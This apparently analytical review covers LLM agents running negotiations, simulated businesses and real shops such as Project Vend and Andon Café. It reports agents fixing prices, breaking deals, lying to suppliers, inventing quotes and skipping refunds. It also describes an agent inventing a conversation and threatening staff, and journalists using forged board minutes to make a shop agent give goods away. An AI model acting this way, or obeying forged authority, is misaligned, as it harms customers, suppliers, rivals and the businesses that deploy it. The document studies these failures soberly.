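Companies can negotiate over quantities as well as prices. Jannelli, Schöpf and colleagues (2024), in *Agentic LLMs in the Supply Chain*, tested agents that agree on order sizes, in a simulated chain of three companies with a spike in customer demand. In some set-ups, each agent had a tool that forecast the next order from recent ones. When two neighbors negotiated, their tools' forecasts set the upper and lower limits, and the agents had three exchanges to settle on an order. They usually chose something near the average. The table shows the chain's total cost:

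| Set-up | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LLM alone | 221,532 | 172,624 |
| Sharing information | 80,822 | 116,508 |
| Forecasting tool | 15,967 | 16,645 |
| Sharing information and tool | 25,947 | 13,431 |
| Negotiating around the tool | 12,790 | 15,393 |

The tool without any LLM cost 16,645, so it accounts for most of the improvement. Negotiation cut the cost by another 23% with Flash and 8% with Pro, but the Pro agents did better when they used the tool and shared information without negotiating. The researchers ran each set-up once, on one pattern of demand, so these smaller differences could be due to chance. All the set-ups with the tool easily beat a traditional reorder rule, which cost 159,094, but that rule is a weak benchmark because a simple forecast cost about a tenth as much.

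In a second test, the goal was to keep orders steady. The tool this time was the economic order quantity, a formula that companies normally use to decide how large a batch to buy:

$$\text{order} = \sqrt{\frac{2 \times \text{average demand} \times \text{cost of ordering}}{\text{cost of holding stock}}}$$

The researchers set both costs to 1. If average demand is 10 units, the formula orders about 4.5 every period, which is steady but covers less than half of demand. This probably explains why the formula alone cost 212,223. With Pro, negotiating around the formula produced the steadiest orders of any set-up but cost 114,980, about twice as much as sharing information without the formula. A company that judged its agents only by how steady their orders were would choose the more expensive set-up. Jannelli and colleagues conclude that people still need to be involved in these decisions.

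Agents that bargain over price nearly always reach a deal, but the agreement rate doesn't measure how good the deals are. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, nine models reached agreement in 98.9% of 9,840 simulated negotiations. If a part costs the supplier $6 to make and is worth $10 to the buyer, a buying agent that agrees to pay $9.90 closes a deal that gives the supplier almost all of the gain. *TERMS Bench*, a test of 13 LLM agents, found that the most advanced models nearly always closed a deal but differed in how much value they won and how well they complied with the rules.

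An agent's results also depend on what it knows. *Talking terms* (Pan, Wu and Kirshner, *Decision Sciences*, 2025) studies how information affects LLMs' bargaining in a supply chain. *AI exhibits human-like bargaining behaviour*, an article from the warehouse-equipment company Mecalux, appears to summarize the results. It reports that LLMs tend to accept less profitable deals than people do, especially when production costs rise, and that they bargain less efficiently when they can't see cost data. If this second-hand account is right, a disruption would be a bad time to rely on such an agent, since costs tend to rise and suppliers have little reason to reveal them.

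Revilla and Saenz, in *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, report that Walmart's AI negotiates replenishment terms for low-margin items the company buys often. "AI" could mean an LLM or an older chatbot with scripted offers, so Walmart's experience may be weak evidence about LLM agents.

Anyone reporting savings from automated negotiation should specify whether the alternative was a human negotiator or no negotiation at all. Suppose an agent gets 2% off a contract that nobody had renegotiated for years. The company saves 2%, but a junior buyer might have got 3%.

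### How much authority companies give

Revilla and Saenz describe companies moving from assisted to semi-autonomous to fully autonomous negotiation. An extract from the MIT Center for Transportation and Logistics, where Saenz runs a laboratory, gives an example of the assisted stage. A utilities company uses software from Luminance that spots chances to renew a contract early at a discount. The software drafts the contract and may write the email, but doesn't send it.

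Walmart's system is in the fully autonomous group and closes deals by itself, but only within preset bounds and for one kind of purchase. *Brave new procurement deals* (2025), a study partly funded by the Dutch procurement association Nevi, likewise reports that buyers use negotiation chatbots for non-critical purchases. At JD.com, agents draft and recommend. In these cases, agents act alone only where one bad deal costs little. That is sensible, but it means their record provides little evidence of how they would handle a component shortage.

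These individual examples can't show how common each arrangement is. A survey could, but only if its questions covered authority directly. A company that says it uses AI agents in procurement might have a drafting assistant or an agent that signs contracts. It would be more useful to ask how large an order the agent can place without human approval, what share of spending it handles that way, and whether its limits change when a supplier fails. Logistics companies would need to give similar detail, such as whether an agent can book a carrier or only suggest one.

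### Why company results look better than they should

Companies have good reasons to publish successes and keep quiet about failures. Suppose 20 retailers try an agent that has no effect, and each retailer's stock availability varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. About three of them will see a rise of at least 2 points by luck, averaging about 3 points. If only those three publish their results, the agent will appear to add 3 points. JD.com's 2–3% gain in stock fulfillment may well be real, but without a control group, luck could also explain a gain of that size at one company.

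A control group would solve much of this problem. JD.com could give the agents to a random half of its departments and calculate

$$\text{effect} = (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{agent}} - (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{no agent}}$$

If availability rose from 92% to 95% in the departments with agents and from 92% to 94% in the others, the agents would have added about 1 percentage point, not 3.

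Annual averages can also hide failures during a disruption. Suppose a port closure affects a company for 10 days, and the agent's mistakes reduce availability by 30 points each day. The annual average falls by only about 0.8 points, which a gain of 2 points on ordinary days would more than offset. Qi and colleagues give no separate results for periods of disruption, and AlMahri and colleagues analyzed a real disruption only in hindsight.

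Some of the bias works against the agents, because several of these studies used older models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5. Current models might do considerably better, but studies of them would still need a comparison.

Companies could produce better evidence cheaply. Any company whose agents were drafting orders when Typhoon Dolphin shut Chinese ports in August 2026 could check what the agents proposed, what staff changed and what happened next. It could also calculate what its old formula would have ordered from the same data. Estimating the cost of those orders would take a simulation, because nobody placed them. But counting how often staff overruled the agents before, during and after the closure would give some idea of whether the agents got worse when supply stopped.

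## Simulated businesses run by an agent for months or a year

An agent in a simulated business has full autonomy, often for a year, unlike most agents that companies use. An early mistake can therefore affect everything later, which a test of a single task can't measure.

### Running a vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (2025), by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of the AI testing company Andon Labs, put agents in charge of a simulated vending machine. Each step was simple, such as emailing a supplier or restocking the machine, but the agents often did worse as a run went on. In one run, an agent assumed its goods had arrived because the delivery date had come, and tried to load them too early. When that failed, it decided the business was finished instead of checking again later. It then reported the machine's daily fee, which it still had to pay, as a crime.

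Vending-Bench 2 is harder. The agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. Some suppliers overcharge, deliver late or go bankrupt, and customers demand refunds. The score is the money left at the end, averaged over five runs. In spring 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored $7,204 and GPT-5.4 scored $6,144, according to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*. The newest score is $11,182, averaged by Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports this as the result of a contest between several agents, but TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, lists it as a solo score and gives Opus 5 about $7,000 in the contest. There seems to be no public score for any model released in November.

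These scores often appear next to an estimate of $63,000, which no human has earned. Andon Labs calculated that a good strategy could make $206 a day for 302 days, or about $62,000 on top of the starting cash. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calls the figure an estimate but then treats it as "skilled-human performance". Opus 5's balance is 18% of the estimate, which leaves plenty of room to improve, but a skilled person might also fall well short of it because it was made by the people who built the simulation.

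*AutoVend* (2026) points out that an agent's final balance doesn't show why it did badly. The agent may lose track of its business, for example by believing that goods have arrived when they haven't. It may know the facts but judge them poorly, for example by keeping a high price after sales have stopped. Or it may cheat by lying to a supplier or fixing prices with a rival. Better records would help an agent keep track of deliveries but wouldn't stop it from lying.

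Claude Opus 4.8 had trouble with judgment and record-keeping. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including over $9,000 for a "membership" in one run. It accepted supplier prices about twice those Opus 4.7 negotiated, and it often left its vending machine mostly empty. It also rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run and kept a dozen overlapping notes.

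Opus 4.8 did much better at a lower reasoning setting than at the highest, where it used about five times as many reasoning tokens and had to condense its history more than twice as often. Andon Labs suspects that it lost more information as a result. Extra reasoning might well improve a single order during a storm, but over a year it can leave the agent with less memory of what it has already done.

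### An online store with unreliable suppliers

Vending-Bench 2 includes late and failed deliveries, but its single score can't show how well agents handled them. *MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail. Its agents run an online store for 365 simulated days and choose from 98,843 real products on 1688, a wholesale site owned by Alibaba, where several of the researchers work. Each agent has 26 tools, 2,000 yuan in cash, a 1,000-yuan security deposit and room for 50 products, and can act twice a day.

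The store holds no stock. When a customer orders something, the program buys it from the supplier at the current price and the supplier ships it. Agents therefore never have to decide how much to order, the decision they handled worst in the beer game.

Suppliers may change a price to between 0.9 and 1.5 times its usual level, withdraw a product, or ship 12 to 96 hours late. Each disruption lasts one to four weeks, and the agent can see it immediately. A supplier can also run out of stock if orders come in too fast.

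Changes in supplier prices matter because the program keeps buying automatically. GPT-5.6 Sol set its opening prices at 1.7 times cost or cost plus 6 yuan, whichever was higher, rounded up to end in .9. An item that cost 20 yuan would therefore sell for 34.9. If the supplier then raised its price by half, the profit on each sale would fall from 14.9 yuan to 4.9 until the agent noticed and changed the selling price.

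Refunds and bad reviews take longer to appear. They can come up to a week after delivery, or about 12 days after the order, and the product goes on selling in the meantime. They also lower the store's rating, which affects the sales of every product:

$$\text{orders per hour} = D \times w \times r \times \ell \times \left(\frac{p}{p_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{-\epsilon}$$

$D$ is the product's daily demand in the real data, $w$ is the share that falls in that hour, $p$ is the store's price, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference price and $\epsilon$ measures how sensitive customers are to price. The store's rating sets $r$, which is 1 at 4 stars and 0.35 at 3. Exposure, $\ell$, peaks two weeks after the agent lists a product and falls to about 30% of its peak after six months, so sales fade if the agent stops adding products.

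Shi and colleagues tested eight models in two agent frameworks, three times each, for a total of 48 runs. ReAct is a basic loop of reasoning and tool use, while Hermes adds memory, planning and the ability to run code. Three people with no experience of online selling each ran a store as well. So did a simple rule that dropped any product with a supplier problem or no sales for a week, then filled the gaps using keywords from a daily market report. These are some of the average results:

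| Who ran the store | Final assets (thousand yuan) | Orders | Profit margin | Orders with a problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 217.6 | 9,442 | 35.3% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3.7-Max, Hermes | 59.5 | 1,929 | 46.9% | 15.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Hermes | 52.9 | 3,251 | 40.2% | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ReAct | 40.9 | 996 | 51.3% | 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Hermes | 35.6 | 1,808 | 39.9% | 11.8% |
| Simple rule | 24.5 | 1,605 | 40.3% | 18.0% |
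| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, ReAct | 6.6 | 450 | 41.9% | 14.4% |

The best agent finished with 27.3% of the people's average assets. The simple rule beat 6 of the 16 combinations of model and framework. The comparison group had only three people, and they used a dashboard rather than the agents' tools, but the gap is very large given that they were beginners.

The agents' main weakness was selling too little. Qwen3.7-Max earned about 29 yuan per order in Hermes, more than the people's 23, but it sold only a fifth as many items. The people kept switching to in-season products. In June, the average product in their stores had higher demand than 56% of the catalog, and by December and January that share was above 80%. They also moved to more expensive products as their cash grew, and back to cheaper ones when the expensive ones sold poorly.

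The agents noticed supplier problems, but some gradually stopped doing much else. Qwen3.7-Max in ReAct was active in 68% of its half-day turns early in the year and 23% by the end. Over the same period, supplier checks rose from 14% to 34% of its actions. It rarely looked for new products or changed prices unless something had gone wrong. Shi and colleagues call this pattern control-loop narrowing. Reacting to suppliers protects existing sales, but the store still declines as its listings age.

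Frequent activity wasn't enough to do well either. GPT-5.6 Sol in ReAct was active in nearly every turn all year and made 7,257 tool calls, close to the human figure of 8,311, but it took fewer than 1,000 orders.

The agents responded differently to late feedback. GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K2.6 traced bad outcomes to the product responsible and replaced it. Qwen3.7-Plus kept a risky product to observe it further, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did not change its listings after refunds. The people typically removed a popular but risky product and searched for a similar one, so they kept the demand.

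Some agents made one mistake and then acted on it for months. Opus 4.8 wrongly decided that removing weak products would move their customers to the remaining ones, and cut its range from 47 products to three. Qwen3.7-Max wrongly recorded on day 282 that the year would end on day 285, and stopped filling empty slots with 83 days left. Kimi K2.6 concluded on day 104 of one run that its store couldn't recover, then did nothing in 355 of the remaining 523 turns. Qwen3.7-Max's error was factual, while the other two agents had accurate information about their stores but drew bad conclusions from it.

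The share of problem orders combines stockouts and late shipments with cancellations, refunds and reviews, so the results can't show how much money each agent lost to supplier problems. Those problems were also mild, since each affected one product out of as many as 50 and the agent could usually find something else to sell. No run tested a port closure, which would hit many suppliers at once and give an agent far more alerts to react to.

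### How early mistakes compound

*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) simulates a startup in which early mistakes make later months harder. The agent has $200,000, eight employees and a year to sell technical work. Earning a client's trust can cut the work on its jobs by up to half and leads to better offers. But each completed job permanently raises the pay of the employees who worked on it. About a third of the clients offer good fees, then at least triple the work after the agent accepts. A missed deadline costs 35% of the promised fee.

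Judging by the paper's salary ranges, payroll starts at about $47,000 a month, so the company can survive about four months without income. An agent that takes trap jobs in that time pays wages and penalties and builds little trust with good clients, so its next jobs take longer. The best models concentrated on one or two clients early and were clearly ahead of the others after about 60 days.

Of the 12 models, Claude Opus 4.6, GLM-5 and GPT-5.4 finished with over $1 million on average, while seven finished with less than they started with. Of the 36 runs, 14 ended in bankruptcy. Each agent could see only its last 20 turns and any notes it had saved. The three best models used their notes to list bad clients, but in two-thirds of all runs the agent never recorded any.

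Other agents wrote sensible rules and then broke them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote that it should take one job at a time, then accepted four on the next turn without inspecting them. Grok 4.20 recorded that it was running out of money, but with six days of cash left it accepted a job from a client whose jobs had always failed. Even Opus 4.6 once took a job from a client on its blacklist. A buyer who asks an agent to keep a list of unreliable suppliers would therefore do better to have software block orders to those suppliers.

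On YC-Bench, Sonnet 4.6 went bankrupt in two of its three runs, while GPT-5.4 never did. Yet Sonnet had scored higher than GPT-5.4 on Vending-Bench 2, where the effects of a bad price show up the next day. A good result in one simulated business is therefore weak evidence of how an agent will do in another, especially one where feedback comes later. YC-Bench has no outside shocks, so it tests how an agent recovers from its own mistakes rather than from a supply disruption.

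Running out of cash can end a business even sooner. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) tested 18 models on a year of online selling, and four went bankrupt in some of their runs. Two GPT-5.5 stores failed as early as day 17, before receiving any money from sales. GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most, with about 14 times its starting stake, but ranked 16th for avoiding fraud.

*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) tests agents on running a simulated startup for 500 days. The strongest agents wrote programs to forecast customer losses and future cash, but they still had trouble combining these forecasts with changing conditions and day-to-day decisions.

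### Price-fixing, broken deals and invented quotes

In Vending-Bench Arena, the competitive version, several agents run machines in the same area and can email each other. Customers almost always choose the cheapest drink, so agents can earn more by agreeing to keep prices high, and an agent that breaks the agreement can earn even more. In the July 2026 contest, drinks cost the agents $1.50 each, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. After the others agreed, Sol charged $2.14, according to a TechCrunch article quoted by Reece (2026).

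If customers buy 90 drinks a day, three agents that keep the agreement each make 30 × $0.65 = $19.50 a day. Sol could make up to 90 × $0.64 = $57.60 a day by undercutting the others, until they responded.

Anthropic's models varied a lot in their conduct during 2026:

| Model | Price-fixing | Dealings with suppliers | Refunds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Recruited all three rivals to a cartel | Lied about loyalty and invented quotes | Promised refunds and didn't pay them |
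| Claude Opus 4.8 | Took part, but less often than earlier models | No deception found | No deception found |
| Claude Fable 5 | The only model to start cartels in five Arena runs | Invented a lower quote | Considered not paying |
| Claude Opus 5 | Joined or proposed deals, then broke 11 | Invented quotes | Ignored complaints |

Opus 4.6 told one supplier that it ordered over 500 units a month "exclusively from you", although it also bought from others and ordered from that supplier only once more. The supplier cut its price by 40%, according to Claude World, a site that summarized Andon Labs' findings. Futurism reports that the model also steered rivals toward expensive suppliers and later denied it.

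Opus 4.8 didn't lie to suppliers in any of the examples Andon Labs found, but it helped fix prices. In one case it raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%, and it often threatened a price war against agents that charged less than the agreed price.

Fable 5 returned to deceiving suppliers and planned to make a competitor dependent on it as a wholesale customer so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that in the company's other simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.10 on Fisher's exact test). Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more chances to collude, but even allowing for this, it proposed coordination more than twice as often.

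Opus 5 broke 11 agreements across its Arena runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. In one run, Opus 5 dropped a deal with Kimi and hid this for a week, while Kimi lost customers to both rivals. Opus 5 also started a wholesale business and offered other agents discounts if they followed its retail prices. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* adds that Opus 5 recognized price-fixing could break the Sherman Act, a US competition law, but later proposed similar deals. It paid customers only $8.54 in refunds across six Arena runs.

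Anthropic had reported a few days earlier that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behavior among its recent models. Both results could be right, because Anthropic used its standard audits, while the Arena gives agents a profit target and rivals to beat. The Arena is probably more relevant to a company choosing a purchasing agent, since a buyer also has targets and a reason to bluff.

Cheating didn't reliably raise profits. Opus 4.6's lie won it a large discount, and Opus 4.7 was both deceptive and good at trading. But Fable 5 finished its Arena contest behind Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which never accepted an offer to fix prices. Opus 5 broke the most agreements in July but came second, with about $7,000 to Sol's $7,400. So training an agent to be honest needn't make it a bad trader. Opus 4.8's losses came largely from scams, high prices and an empty machine, which have little to do with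 honesty.

### Whether the agents treat it as a game

One objection to these findings is that the agents know nobody is getting hurt, and they often write this themselves. When Fable 5 considered skipping a payment, it noted that "customers are part of the simulation anyway". Opus 4.8 reasoned that the simulation allowed price coordination. Their behavior in a simulation may not predict how they would act in a real business, just as many people who bluff at poker are honest with their suppliers at work. The agents' instructions also tell them to make as much money as possible.

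Knowing that the test isn't real may explain some of the cheating, but that doesn't make the agents safe to use. Fable 5 wrote that price-fixing was "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" and then proposed it later in the same run. GPT-5.5 refused every cartel in the same simulation, so knowing that it isn't real can't be the whole explanation.

The reasons agents give for behaving well also matter. Opus 4.8 refused to collude, apparently to avoid punishment, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about ethics and integrity. An agent that behaves well only when it expects to get caught is a poor choice for a company that can't read all of the agent's emails.

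According to TechFeed, Petersson answers that nobody has shown that models can tell a simulation from real business as reliably as people can tell a video game from real life. A purchasing agent receives emails and account balances as text whether the business is simulated or real. If it mistakes a real supplier for part of a test, it sends that supplier the invented quote.

The game explanation also covers only the cheating. Playing to win doesn't explain why an agent would spend $9,000 on a fake membership, forget what day the year ends or leave its machine empty. Those failures are just as worrying whether or not the agent believes the business is real.

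Andon Labs could settle part of the question fairly cheaply by repeating the Arena with a clear instruction not to deceive suppliers or coordinate prices. If the misconduct stopped, a company could prevent much of it with a written policy. If it continued, the company would need to check the agent's messages as well as its spending. Real shops such as Project Vend and Andon Market provide another kind of evidence because their agents deal with actual customers and suppliers.

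## Real shops and a café run by an agent

Andon Labs and the AI company Anthropic have tested agents in businesses that buy real goods and serve real people. Project Vend, a shop in Anthropic's offices, lost money at first but made a profit in most weeks by late 2025. Andon Market, a boutique in San Francisco, and Andon Café in Stockholm both opened in April 2026, and neither had made a profit at last report. The agents also had different powers to buy:

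| Business | Models | How the agent buys stock |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Project Vend, phase one | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Through a person |
| Project Vend, phase two | Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5 | Through a person |
| Andon Café | Google's Gemini, then GPT-5.5 | From its own budget |
| Andon Market | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | With a company card |

### The first phase of Project Vend

The first shop was a small fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run it under the name Claudius. The agent searched the web for products, set prices and answered customers, who were Anthropic employees, on Slack. It kept notes because the shop's full history wouldn't fit in its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. It ordered goods by emailing Andon Labs, whose staff posed as a wholesaler and also stocked the fridge.

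Claudius was better at buying than at selling. It reordered when stock ran low and quickly found suppliers for unusual requests, such as a Dutch chocolate milk. But it quoted prices for tungsten cubes without checking what they cost. The shop's value fell most steeply when Claudius bought a lot of metal cubes and then sold them for less than it had paid. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink, which sell for $15 online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind. For a while it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

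Employees also talked the agent into discounts, which reduce profit by a larger percentage than they reduce the price. If an item costs $2 and sells for $3, a 25% discount lowers the price to $2.25 and the profit from $1 to $0.25. Claudius offered 25% off to Anthropic employees, and one employee pointed out that they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius agreed and announced a plan to end discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

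On March 31, 2025, the agent invented a conversation about restocking with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist. When a real employee corrected the agent, it threatened to find another restocking service. The next day it told customers that it would deliver their goods in person, wearing a blue blazer. The invented conversation would worry a buyer more than the promise to deliver in person, because an agent that wrongly treats a delivery as arranged has no reason to order the goods.

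The agents in Andon Labs' simulations lied to suppliers and fixed prices, whereas Claudius mostly gave too much away. Anthropic suspects that training the model to be helpful made it too willing to agree to requests. This difference doesn't prove that agents behave better in real businesses, because Claudius had no rivals to collude with, its customers were colleagues, and it ran on an older model than the agents that cheated.

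### What changed in the second phase

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how the company and Andon Labs then rebuilt the shop. They moved Claudius to newer models and gave it a stock system that always showed what it had paid for each item. Claudius also got a web browser for comparing suppliers, a customer database, reminders, and payment links that let it collect money before ordering.

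The new instructions also made Claudius look up the price and delivery time before it answered a request for a new product. Its prices rose and its promised delivery times got longer, but both became more realistic. Anthropic counts this among the changes that helped most. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared as the phase went on, and the business added a second machine in San Francisco and one each in New York and London.

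A person still made every purchase, because Anthropic deliberately gave Claudius no way to pay so that it would have to check with someone first. The agent did have a lot of freedom over prices and refunds. The profitable weeks show that an agent can help run a small shop under that arrangement, but they don't show that a company can let an agent buy things without human approval. Anthropic doesn't report how often people refused or corrected an order, or whether the profits allow for model fees or the hours people spent stocking the machines.

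It is also hard to tell which change made the shop profitable, because Anthropic kept adjusting the models, tools and prompts while the shop was running. The employees who shopped there had also begun to tire of haggling. Some tungsten cubes became profitable, which was much easier after Andon Labs bought a laser to engrave them itself. This is a guess, but the cost display probably helped a good deal, since the worst loss in the first phase came from selling below cost.

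### One agent supervising another

Anthropic also gave Claudius a boss, a second agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets. Claudius needed its approval for financial decisions. After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash refused just over a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers and approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both gave up all the revenue from a sale, whereas a discount gives up only part of it. Anthropic concludes that the shop may have made money despite having Cash as its boss.

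Cash was not very reliable with numbers either. In one message it told Claudius that the shop had taken $2,649.20 toward a target of $15,000 and had $12,287.25 to go, when the right figure was $12,350.80. The error is small, but ordinary software would not have made it. On some nights the two agents wrote to each other for hours about "eternal transcendence", until Anthropic largely stopped this with firmer prompts.

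Both agents ran on the same model, which limits what the second one could add. Two agents that each miss 30% of bad requests would both miss only 9% (0.3 × 0.3) if their mistakes were unrelated. If they always made the same mistakes, both would miss 30%, and the company would be paying for a second agent that added no protection. Anthropic says that Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots.

For example, an engineer asked the shop to fix a price now for a large quantity of onions to be bought in January. Cash proposed 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, the middle of one supplier's price range. The customer would buy the onions directly, and the shop would pay the difference if the price rose or collect it if the price fell. If a bad harvest doubled the price to $1.30, the shop would owe $260 and would have no onions to sell at the higher price. Neither agent objected. The deal ended only when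 another employee told them that a US law from 1958 bans such contracts. It would have been a bad idea even if it were legal, because the shop was taking on a customer's supply risk, apparently for no fee.

A third agent, which designed and ordered custom clothing and other merchandise, worked out better. Many of its products sold at a decent profit. Anthropic thinks the clear division of work was part of the reason, because it let Claudius focus on food and drinks. So adding agents may help when each has its own job, but a second copy of the same model is a weak check on the first.

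### The Wall Street Journal trial

In November 2025, Anthropic let journalists at the Wall Street Journal try both versions of the shop for three weeks. According to an account in To Vima by Joanna Stern, the reporter who stocked the machine, the first version stuck to its rules while only a few people were in the chat but followed them less reliably after nearly 70 journalists joined. One of them spent more than 140 messages convincing it that it was a Soviet vending machine, and it announced a free-for-all. Another cited a company rule he had invented and told it to stop charging, and it cut every price to zero. Around the same time, it approved buying a PlayStation 5, a live fish and several bottles of wine, then gave them all away. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red.

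The second version had a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Cash as its supervisor. For a while it refused price cuts and special requests. Then a journalist produced forged board minutes suspending Cash's powers and all sales for profit. Claudius discussed them with Cash, Cash accepted the decision, and everything became free again.

Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that a long message history had filled the context window and made the agent lose track of its goals, which may explain why it weakened over time. But the forgery exposed a simpler problem. Neither agent could reliably check who was entitled to give it orders, and Cash learned of the supposed board decision from the agent it was supervising. A fixed list of people allowed to change the rules, stored in software that no chat message could edit, would have prevented this however long the conversation got. Criminals already try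 the same kind of trick on purchasing departments by posing as a supplier and announcing a new bank account.

If the trial kept Anthropic's rule on payments, a person placed the order for the PlayStation. The organizers wanted to see what would go wrong, so they had a reason to let it through. An approver in a company wouldn't have that reason, but might well let a strange order through out of inattention. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team behind the test, told Stern that the model had fewer safeguards than the Claude models Anthropic sells. He also considered the trial enormous progress over what earlier models would have done.

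### Andon Café

Andon Labs gave an agent called Mona "a lease, a budget and full operational authority" for a café in Stockholm, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). People make and serve the coffee, and Mona instructs them over Slack.

Mona did well at the one-time tasks of opening a café. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona arranged electricity and internet, got permits for outdoor seating, and opened accounts with bread and pastry wholesalers. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs told The Tico Times (2026) that Mona also posted job ads, interviewed applicants by phone and chose whom to hire.

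Mona handled daily ordering badly. On some days it ordered too much bread, and on others it ordered too late, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. The late orders are more worrying, since a sensible plan would never leave the café with no bread because an order was late. Some leftover bread can be reasonable. As in the newsvendor problem, a café that loses more on a missed sale than on unsold bread should expect to throw some away on most days.

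Mona also ordered 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and four first-aid kits for a café with only a handful of workers. Andon Labs' own account, quoted by Willison (2026), adds 120 eggs, although the café has no stove. When staff pointed this out, Mona suggested a high-speed oven, in which the eggs would probably have exploded. It also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. A barista, Kajetan Grzelczak, put such purchases on a "wall of shame" behind the counter, according to Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*

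Petersson blames the limited context window. As new messages come in, old ones drop out, and Mona then "completely forgets what she has ordered in the past". Suppose it orders 1,000 napkins on Monday for Friday delivery, and the order drops out of its context on Wednesday. If it checks the stock on Thursday, it finds none and orders another 1,000. The effect is the same as when Sterman's worst players ignored the supply line, but his players could look up what they had ordered and gave it too little weight, while Mona may not have had the information at all.

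If Petersson is right, ordinary software could easily fix the problem by keeping a list of open orders and adding it to every prompt, much as the second phase of Project Vend did with the cost of each item. But forgetting explains only some of the bad orders. It could explain the napkins if they built up over several orders, but not the eggs or the canned tomatoes, which were mistakes the first time Mona ordered them. Those mistakes came from not knowing the kitchen or the menu, and a list of past orders wouldn't have prevented them.

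Andon Labs later moved Mona from Gemini to GPT-5.5. Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) describes a visit in June. By then the agent was checking supplies down to the box, and it asked why a table hadn't bought cinnamon buns. But the café had no buns that day because Mona hadn't ordered any, and most of the menu was unavailable. Mona had also booked an event for 150 people without telling the staff.

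The café had gone from buying too much to buying too little. The new model could explain the change, but so could the nearly empty account, which would lead a careful manager to buy less. Nobody ran the two models side by side, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

Missed deliveries were small disruptions. Mona, the agent, scheduled one delivery for 5 a.m. on a Sunday, when the driver had no key or door code and nowhere to leave the boxes. A supplier would count that delivery as on time, even though the café didn't get its goods. The agent's order records might not show the problem, so somebody might have to tell Mona about it.

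The employees had to deal with some of the disorder. Grzelczak said that Mona messaged him at all hours of the night, forgot his requests for time off and often asked him to pay for purchases up front with his own money. A spending cap on an agent's account doesn't stop the agent from asking an employee to buy something and claim the money back.

### The café's money

By mid-May, when PYMNTS reported that business had boomed, the café had taken just over $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 left of a budget of more than $21,000. Much of the money went on one-time setup costs, according to Daily Sabah, so the early loss looks worse than it was.

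The café's finances were worse in June. A screen in the café showed 18,486 kronor left out of 300,000 (about $28,000), a loss of 93.8%. Earlier reports gave a lower starting figure, so Andon Labs may have added money in between. On the day Nextgov/FCW visited, the café had lost another 715 kronor before lunch. At 715 kronor a day, the remaining money would have lasted 26 days.

The café was still open in November, so it must have cut its losses sharply or received more money. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports fewer than 10 purchases on most days. On many of those days, the fees for running the model matched or exceeded the café's revenue, so it couldn't have made a profit even if the coffee, rent and staff had been free.

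Sales in the first month were about $200 a day. If a typical purchase is $8, ten purchases a day bring in $80, so sales had probably fallen by more than half by November. Likely reasons include fading novelty and the many items missing from the menu. At ten purchases a day and two napkins per purchase, the 6,000 napkins would last 300 days.

Model fees depend partly on how the system is designed. A café with ten customers needs few decisions a day, so it might spend less if simple software reordered bread and called the model only when something unusual happened. A person or program would also have to decide what counts as unusual.

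### Andon Market

At Andon Market, the agent had more money and a harder commercial problem. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district, then gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to make a profit. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and hired the staff. Luna also used Yelp to find painters for the shop, according to a company post quoted in Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store*.

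Choosing what a new boutique should sell is a different task from reordering bread, because the shop has no past sales to learn from and an ordering formula can't predict whether people in Cow Hollow want board games. Luna picked books, candles, prints, games, branded merchandise and tungsten cubes (the cubes are mentioned in Sherwood News' *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market*). The books included Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which is about the dangers of advanced AI.

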